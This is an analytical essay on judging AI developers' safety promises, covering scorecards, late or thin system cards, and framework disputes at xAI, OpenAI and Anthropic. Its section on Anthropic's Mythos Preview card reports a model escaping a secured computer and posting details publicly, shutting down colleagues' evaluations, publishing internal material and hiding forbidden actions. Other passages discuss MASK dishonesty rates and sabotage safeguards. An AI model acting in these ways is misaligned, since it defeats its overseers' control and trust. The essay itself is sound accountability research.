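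A company can also keep a promise that required little of it. Several companies promised the White House that they would reward people for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the wording was loose enough to allow a scheme that excluded many of the problems with models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, from their schemes. A reader should therefore record how much a promise required as well as whether the company kept it.

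### What the main scorecards measure

Three scorecards compare many companies at once. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, turns the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition of the index, scores how much companies disclose about their models, from the training data to the number of users.

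| Scorecard | Companies and indicators | Evidence | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | 52% | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Public documents, news reports, model tests and a company survey, to June 2026 | 1.27 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 |
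| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Reports by seven of the companies; public documents for the other six | 41 out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

For the White House study, two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed partly because the commitments use vague phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams". The team wrote some of its more specific criteria after it had started reading the evidence.

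Some of the scores are odd. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, largely because companies that make no such models received full marks. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Palantir is listed among the 11 companies that scored zero for the security of model weights, but the paper's detailed table gives it full marks. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average for that commitment is 23%, not 17%.

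The Future of Life Institute's panel had seven members, including AI researchers and governance specialists. Each graded the subjects closest to their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages differed from how the companies did business and what they argued for in legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is an expert judgement about three companies, based largely on their leaders' public statements. Nobody counted how many promises the companies had kept, and the finding is little help in judging whether the test results in a system card are accurate.

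The index contains better evidence on whistleblowing, because the panel compared companies' written policies with separate evidence of what happened to employees who spoke up. That evidence drew on past incidents and accounts from outside the company. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, reviewers found that what happened did not match the policy.

The institute also has its own views. It gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be careful and honest without doing either.

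### Why a disclosure score cannot test disclosure

A low score may mean only that a company published nothing, as with the zeros for weight security. Using such scores to show that companies that disclose more behave better would be circular, because the scores themselves depend on disclosure.

New disclosures can also raise the scores without any change in security. A year after the White House study stopped collecting evidence, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies described their measures against the theft of model weights. They attribute this better result to new disclosures that their own index had prompted. The companies may also have improved their security, but the scores don't measure that. The two studies cover different companies. They also share two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.

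The same index shows how much a score can depend on who prepares the report. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the research team compiled reports for the other six from public material. The company-written reports scored about twice as high on average, mainly because they contained information the team could not have found. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, the gap was much smaller, at 4.6 points against 3.5.

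Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the set of companies changed. A few direct comparisons are possible. For instance, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish, but argue that this makes the comparison fairer. They note that most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of compliance. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

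A scorecard based on publications can measure follow-through directly when the promise was to publish, which is a good reply to the charge of circularity. The sixth White House commitment was to report publicly on models, and the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but only 5 reported their safety evaluations. The transparency index found a similar gap a year later, when 12 of 13 companies published tests of capability but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at launch.

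Companies are evidently more likely to keep a promise to publish information when it helps sell the model. But publishing safety evaluations does not show that a company ran them well or acted on the results. To learn whether companies that disclose more also behave better in private, someone has to compare their disclosures with evidence from other sources.

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a crude test of whether companies that disclose more also behave better. The panel graded companies separately on information sharing and on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, known incidents and military use. With the letters converted to points, the correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of that comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other six, among which the correlation is only about 0.3. Nine companies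 are too few to settle the question, the benchmarks measure models more than company conduct, and reviewers who admired a company's openness may have graded it more generously on current harms.

### Which promises come to light

Outsiders are more likely to learn of broken promises than kept ones, because people complain, leak or sue over broken ones. Suppose companies make 100 promises and keep 80. If outsiders discover half of the 20 broken promises but confirm only a tenth of the kept ones, the public record will contain ten broken promises and eight kept ones. A reader would conclude that companies break more than half their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

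Groups that look for violations add to this effect. Gallagher draws on the records of the Midas Project, which tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies, and sorts the failures by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed the rules. These categories help explain how promises fail, but they can't show how often, because they don't include promises that companies kept.

Company publications have the opposite bias, because a company can announce the promises it keeps without mentioning the ones it breaks. The White House study excluded leaks and press reports, so the whistleblower's account of GPT-4o's one-week test could not have affected OpenAI's score. OpenAI received full marks for having people try to make its models misbehave.

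Press coverage of broken promises also favors secretive companies. A company that breaks four of its 20 precise promises may appear in the press several times, while a rival that makes two vague promises gives reporters nothing to compare with its conduct, even if it behaves worse. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed about how to assess whistleblowing at three such companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that employees can speak safely or that they are too frightened to speak.

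A scorecard that penalises companies for breaking promises, but not for promises they never made, gives them a reason to promise less. A company that makes ten testable promises and breaks two may well be more careful than one that makes none, and readers know more about the first company.

The best protection against these biases is to list all of a company's promises and code each one as kept, broken or impossible to check. If a framework contains 30 promises, and the company has kept 12 and broken 3 but nobody can check the other 15, then it has kept between 40% and 90% of them. Leaving out those 15 would give a rate of 80%, which is right only if the company keeps them as often as the promises people can check, even though it risks much less by breaking them.

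## Model cards and system cards

A card can appear too late to be useful, its evidence may not support its conclusion, or later evidence may contradict what the developer wrote in it about its own conduct. These failures can occur separately. For example, a developer can publish a card on release day but draw a conclusion that the results don't support, or publish an accurate card late.

Anyone can check the timing, because the dates are usually public. Checking the reasoning takes some expertise but no inside information. Checking the account of what the developer did requires internal records or witnesses to the testing, which outsiders have rarely had.

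### Cards that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a company statement, first sent on 2 April, that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. Doshi said that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a card at the production launch. But TIME later reported that Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's comments.

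Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, the company promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon" and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. On 28 April, it added 17 pages on specific tests, concluding that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June.

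Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested two explanations for why the card was late and lacked detail. Google might not have finished testing when it released the model, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until the full launch. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The dates fit either explanation. A policy of waiting for the full launch would be less worrying than unfinished tests, but it would still leave people using the preview without the results.

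On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The parliamentarians wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and name the outside testers and say when they did their work (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

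Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would probably have assumed that the institute received the model before its release.

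Whether Google broke a promise is less clear than the letter suggests, because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline for publishing a safety report. Most people would expect a report at release, and by that standard "kept late" is a fair code. Google's use of the word "experimental" is closer to a reinterpretation after the fact.

The Seoul signatories also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* says Google explicitly violated this promise by not disclosing whether governments had tested the model. Five months after the model became public, Google told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the government institute.

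OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, before publishing its system card. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. *We’re in Deep Research*, a commentary from the time, complained that OpenAI had published neither a card nor a reason for its absence, two days after publishing one for a different model, o3-mini. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February. Willison (2025) noted that the company began offering the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers the same day.

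OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the Pro launch and more tests before widening access. OpenAI seems to have treated the wider launch as the deadline for the card. A company that releases a product in stages can choose which stage counts as the release, and Google was asked in the UK letter to give up that choice.

| Model | First public release | Safety documentation | Gap |
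|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | Card on 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, test details on 28 April | 22 and 34 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August | At least four weeks |
| Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | Results in another model's card | About 7 days |

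OpenAI said it published nothing on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", given that the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The White House pledge to publish reports also covers only the most powerful new models, so it may not have applied to GPT-4.1.

A late card is weak evidence of unfinished testing. A developer that has its results can summarise them in a few days, but legal review or a staged launch can also delay a card. These five cases can't show how often cards are late, because they came to light when reporters and campaigners noticed that something was missing.

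### Google's reply on Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses more computation on each question. Google published a separate card for an earlier version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on 1 August 2025. The Decoder reported that "exceptional differences" from earlier models had triggered a review under Google's safety framework. Google had therefore already treated one version of Deep Think as different enough to need its own assessment.

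On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Deep Think was supposed to be running on, had scored 31.1%. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, advertised gold-medal-level results on the written parts of two science olympiads, but Google published no safety results with the launch. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

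The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the company said it had run extra safety tests on the upgrade and that the results supported releasing it. Seven days after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card.

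Deep Think turned out to be running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. By then, Google had corrected its first statement to say that the framework did not technically require tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some anyway and would share them shortly.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) supports part of this. It reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model reached none of the critical capability levels, the points at which Google considers a severe risk possible. Deep Think did considerably worse at hacking than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of running it. If the results are right, users were in no great danger during the week without documentation. But the card doesn't date the tests, so it doesn't show whether Google finished them before 12 February.

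Google's first reply was the more serious problem because it cited an evaluation of a different model. Until Google corrected itself, anyone who accepted the reply would have believed that the published results covered the system they were using.

### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results of dangerous-capability tests in 2025 and concluded that their models were safe enough to release. Critics objected that the reports mostly did not support those conclusions, because the companies rarely explained how they reached them from the test scores.

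OpenAI did not explain why it thought its o3 model was still below its threshold for high biological risk, or what test result would have changed its mind. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have crossed that threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of them. It did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it could hardly measure further improvement.

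The conclusion could still have been right. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill and materials as well as knowledge, so a model could pass all four tests and still be of little use to a novice. But such tests are reassuring only when the score is low. Once a model performs at expert level, other evidence is needed to show that it is safe, and OpenAI did not present sufficient evidence. It could have stated a threshold without revealing how to make a weapon.

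The critics also argued that companies underestimated their models' abilities through poor elicitation (elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can). Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. When other researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous at hacking, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

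A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets, and a real attacker can usually try more than once. Google DeepMind first gave its model one try at an AI research test and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several tries, the figure rose to about 0.72. For comparison, a model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight (1 − 0.85⁸).

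These problems were less severe in some reports. DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest that they were not dangerous in that respect, although DeepMind did not state its thresholds.

The criticism still applies to some 2026 cards. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google says the model gives "highly accurate and actionable information" on chemical, biological and similar weapons but falls short of giving complete instructions for critical stages. The card contains no scores for this or comparison with human experts, and refers readers to a report on the previous model for more detail.

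Google does give numbers for AI research. The model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where scores are relative to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google says the average is below its alert threshold but doesn't say what the threshold is, so readers can't check this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, was more explicit. Its threshold for automated research was compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross this threshold, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outsiders can't check much of the internal evidence behind that judgement, but they can see what the company is claiming and how sure it is.

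The most useful outside check on recent cards comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review of the card for Anthropic's next pair of models. The reviewers compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the new card's strongest benchmark results because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

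OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limitations. CAISS credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

CAISS's strongest criticism was that Anthropic's card reported declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. The card included outside testers' finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reported that the model and its safeguards were worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

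A sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A rise from 10% to 70% would make a model unusable for safety research, while a rise from 0.01% to 0.07% might be tolerable. A summary can overstate or understate the problem, so it is worth checking the table it is based on.

The *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discloses a measure that limits help with building frontier language models, and states that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". This qualifies CAISS's complaint that Anthropic added a background measure that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. People could learn that the measure existed by reading the card, but they would not be told when it had made an answer worse.

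The 2025 criticism therefore remains valid in part. Anthropic's recent cards contain more evidence and clearer thresholds, but readers still depend on the company's summary of results they can't reproduce. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves out much of the reasoning, as the earlier reports did. CAISS reviewed the documents but did not test the models, so its findings show how well the companies report and are only indirect evidence of how carefully they test.

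### GPT-4o and the evidence from court

OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o found that the model could pose certain risks, but the company said they were below the threshold at which it would consider the model unsafe to release. A whistleblower told The Washington Post that the testing took one week, which raises doubts about how much work went into that conclusion but doesn't show that it was wrong.

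Dated test records and internal messages would show which tests OpenAI had finished before the launch. Two sets of court cases might have produced them. The first was Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk claimed that the company had improperly abandoned its charitable mission. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

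Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Sam Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither this testimony nor the ruling establishes how long anyone tested GPT-4o.

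In November 2025 the Associated Press reported on seven lawsuits against OpenAI, brought on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. Tech Justice Law, a group representing plaintiffs, filed three more suits against the company in October 2026.

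These are allegations. If OpenAI has to hand over documents in these cases, they may confirm the warnings or show that they were milder than the plaintiffs claim. Even a proven warning about flattery would not necessarily show that OpenAI misreported its tests for other dangers, such as help with weapons. For now, OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o testing is coded "cannot be checked", because nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and one anonymous source and several unproven complaints are not enough to code it "broken".

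### What Anthropic admitted about Mythos Preview

The card for Claude Mythos Preview contains several disclosures against interest, meaning facts that harm the developer who publishes them. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic adds that the model did not show it could reach its own weights or any of the company's internal systems.

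Anthropic also reported a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, an employee asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In another, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them.

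Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely from 24 February 2026. In its most damaging admission, it wrote in April that it had not been "aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally. It called this kind of surprise "a concerning precedent". Its automated tests had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the behaviour occurred.

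Admissions like these are more believable than reassurances. A company benefits when readers believe its safety review worked, whether or not it did, but usually loses when they believe the review missed something. It therefore has little reason to invent a failure, and readers can be fairly confident that these events happened.

The admissions are also some evidence of care, because a developer that didn't monitor its models might have nothing to report. Anthropic reported using automated software to search coding sessions for cover-ups. But it still chose which incidents to describe, and outsiders can't tell whether it left out worse ones. The severe cases were also less damaging to admit because they involved versions that Anthropic never made generally available, and it described the final model as "greatly improved".

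These findings, like Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking skill, may also work as advertising. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a sceptical blog post, compares the Mythos announcement to P. T. Barnum's methods for drawing crowds and complains that Anthropic put the "same too-dangerous model" on general sale two months later. Anthropic had said in April that it was developing safeguards for future general-access models, so the later sale might mean either that the safeguards were ready or that the first warning was exaggerated.

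This objection is much stronger for some findings than for others. The escape shows that the model is highly skilled, which could attract buyers. Anthropic also emphasizes the model's skill when it explains why its best-behaved model may also be its riskiest. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide who puts clients in more danger than a novice would, because the expert leads harder climbs. But a model that shuts down other people's work puts customers off, and a safety review that misses the problem reflects badly on the company. The admissions about the failed review and the disrupted work therefore deserve more weight than the escape.

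Critics can discourage disclosure if they respond only to what companies admit. When Google launched the upgraded Deep Think without safety results, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin warned of "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny and those that do nothing escape it, as thezvi records. Anthropic's card, by contrast, described dozens of incidents that critics could discuss.

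### What to read first

A card's publication date is the quickest thing to check. The relevant comparison is with the first day anyone outside the company could use the model, whatever the company called that stage. The date staff began using it also matters, if the card gives one. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on the day it announced the model, but its employees had already been using early versions for six weeks.

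Readers also need to know which version was tested, because good results may come from an earlier model or one with different safeguards. Anthropic states that its results come from the final version of Mythos Preview, with safeguards, unless it says otherwise. Google marks which of its severe-risk results for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Deep Think mode.

Readers should look at a card's raw results before its summary. In its table of everyday safety tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google lists only changes from the previous model, such as a 0.33% decline on questions about images. The table doesn't show how safe the previous model was, so readers can't tell from it how safe the new one is. Google also warns that the figures are not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards. It also helps to check how many attempts the model got at each task and whether it had the tools a real user would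 have.

The reader can then look for the threshold, which should be a result that would have led the company to act differently. If the card calls a score acceptable without saying what would have been unacceptable, the score does little to support that conclusion. A threshold is more convincing if the company published it before the test.

The limitations section should describe the model being released. In Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry under known limitations is a link to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, although the newer model scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-2. A useful limitations section describes what the tests could have missed, as Anthropic did when it explained that it struggled to imitate long working sessions in its automated audits.

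Finally, developers sometimes change these documents after publication, and some changes are easy to overlook. The day after releasing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from an older model that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview, and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. It made a more important change to its separate risk report on the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A change log at the front of the report records this correction. Without the log, a reader would need a saved copy of the original to notice the change.

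## Safety frameworks and pledges, with and without legal force

A developer usually publishes a system card after deciding to release the model, but it writes its safety framework before it knows how capable its next models will be, what it would lose by withholding one, or what its rivals will be selling. A framework should therefore constrain the developer's later decisions.

Suppose a company promises in January not to release any model that can plan a serious cyberattack unless a particular safeguard is ready. In June it has such a model, the safeguard isn't ready, and an immediate launch is worth $300 million. The company would probably launch if it had made no promise, but now it has to weigh the $300 million against angry staff, lost customers and, since 2026, a possible lawsuit in California.

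However, the developer controls most of what makes the promise binding. It chooses the threshold, and can word it so loosely that no model clearly crosses it. It usually runs the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also amend the text, so the company in the example could weaken its promise in May and launch in June without breaking it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

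METR lists frameworks from twelve companies. The cases below involve three of these companies and are well known because critics noticed a problem, so they cannot show how often frameworks fail.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August 2025, set an unusually precise condition for deploying any system: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a public test that separates lying from being wrong. Testers ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then put it under pressure to say something else. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

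The rule was easy to check because it combined a public test, a numerical threshold and a consequence. It was also easy to meet, since a model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass. In February, xAI (2025) had published a draft that covered only models it had not yet started to develop, and had promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six.

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI announced the model on 28 August and made it available free through GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other programming tools, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. In its launch post, xAI said it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic". Some users may therefore have had a version when xAI finished the framework, but xAI changed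 the model several times during that period, so the early versions may have scored differently.

xAI's defence was that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It did not mention the 50% limit anywhere in the card. It also weakened its own argument by acknowledging that people could use the model for general chat, which was its stated reason for running the test.

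The defence has some merit, because xAI ran MASK without the software that coding agents normally work in. The score therefore reflects the model's behaviour in conversation and may be a poor guide to its behaviour when writing code. But xAI reported no other test of honesty, and a coding model can do harm by lying about its work, for instance by telling a programmer it has fixed a fault when it hasn't. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for models that act on their own than for ones that only talk.

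xAI's promise is more fairly coded as "reinterpreted after the fact" than as "broken", because a passage at the end of the framework leaves some room for an exception. xAI wrote there that for "a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified, and a coding model is arguably a type of release. There is still a case for "broken", because xAI never claimed to have weighed benefits against risks, and its only example of the exception was a release to trusted parties, whereas anyone could use this model.

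xAI could use the same passage to excuse any score, including 100%, so the milder code does not reflect well on the framework. Even a reader who knew the limit and the model's score could not have predicted whether xAI would release the model.

xAI's next results were close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The model therefore passes or fails depending on which mode the rule covers. Gallagher reports a figure of 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. The limit may have led xAI to train its models to lie less, which is what a limit is for. It may also have led xAI to improve their scores on this particular test without making them more honest elsewhere. The scores alone cannot settle which.

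By April 2026 the comparison was harder still, because the honesty result in xAI's card for Grok 4.20 came from "a modified version" of MASK (xAI, 2026). A company that changes the test can make a threshold easier or harder to meet without changing the number in its framework.

### OpenAI and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought it might enable significant harm through hacking. OpenAI had promised in that framework to add extra safeguards for models at this level, including some against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

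The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and argued that this also violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards against misbehaviour were necessary only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It published this clarification in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

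One critic, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

The other objection was about the evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

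The default matters a great deal when nobody can measure a model's autonomy. If OpenAI had to apply the safeguards unless it could show that a model lacked autonomy, weak evidence would have required it to apply them. Under OpenAI's reading, it needed the safeguards only if it found that the model had autonomy, so it could omit them when the evidence was weak. This default also gives a company less reason to develop a better test.

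The code is "reinterpreted after the fact" because OpenAI explained its reading only when it released the model. If a court agreed with Calvin about the wording, it would have grounds to find that OpenAI broke its promise.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on the case, or confirm or deny an investigation. Unless the office sues, outsiders may never learn whether it examined the complaint.

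OpenAI deserves some credit for acknowledging that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, which is partly why critics could build their case. As Gallagher notes, the acknowledgement is on page 29 of the safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI left it out and wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards".

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained a stronger promise than either of these. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate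 safeguards.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said that it would work towards the industry-wide standards but that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own commitments differ most at the highest level of capability, where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments have changed from promising a result to promising specified work towards it: ambitious security research projects, central logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, better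 internal attacks on its own safeguards, and public reports on this work.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted by Gallagher.

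Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. He argued that it implied a level of security against state-backed thieves that no company could reach in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years. He had never thought a voluntary pause by one company was the main purpose of such policies. He also noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise the text, but he accepted that it was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

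Karnofsky's point about pressure on risk assessments is the most important one for readers of system cards. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company into a ruinous pause, the people assessing the model have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. A strict framework can therefore make the company's test reports less reliable.

Anthropic's statements suggest that the pressure was about to increase. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) said its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

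The competition argument is a reasonable account of what one company can achieve, but it also shows why the original promise was informative. A developer's promise to pause only when it would lose little by pausing reveals little about the developer. The original promise applied even if rivals kept going, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation came closer. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and describes it as abandoning many previous commitments. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

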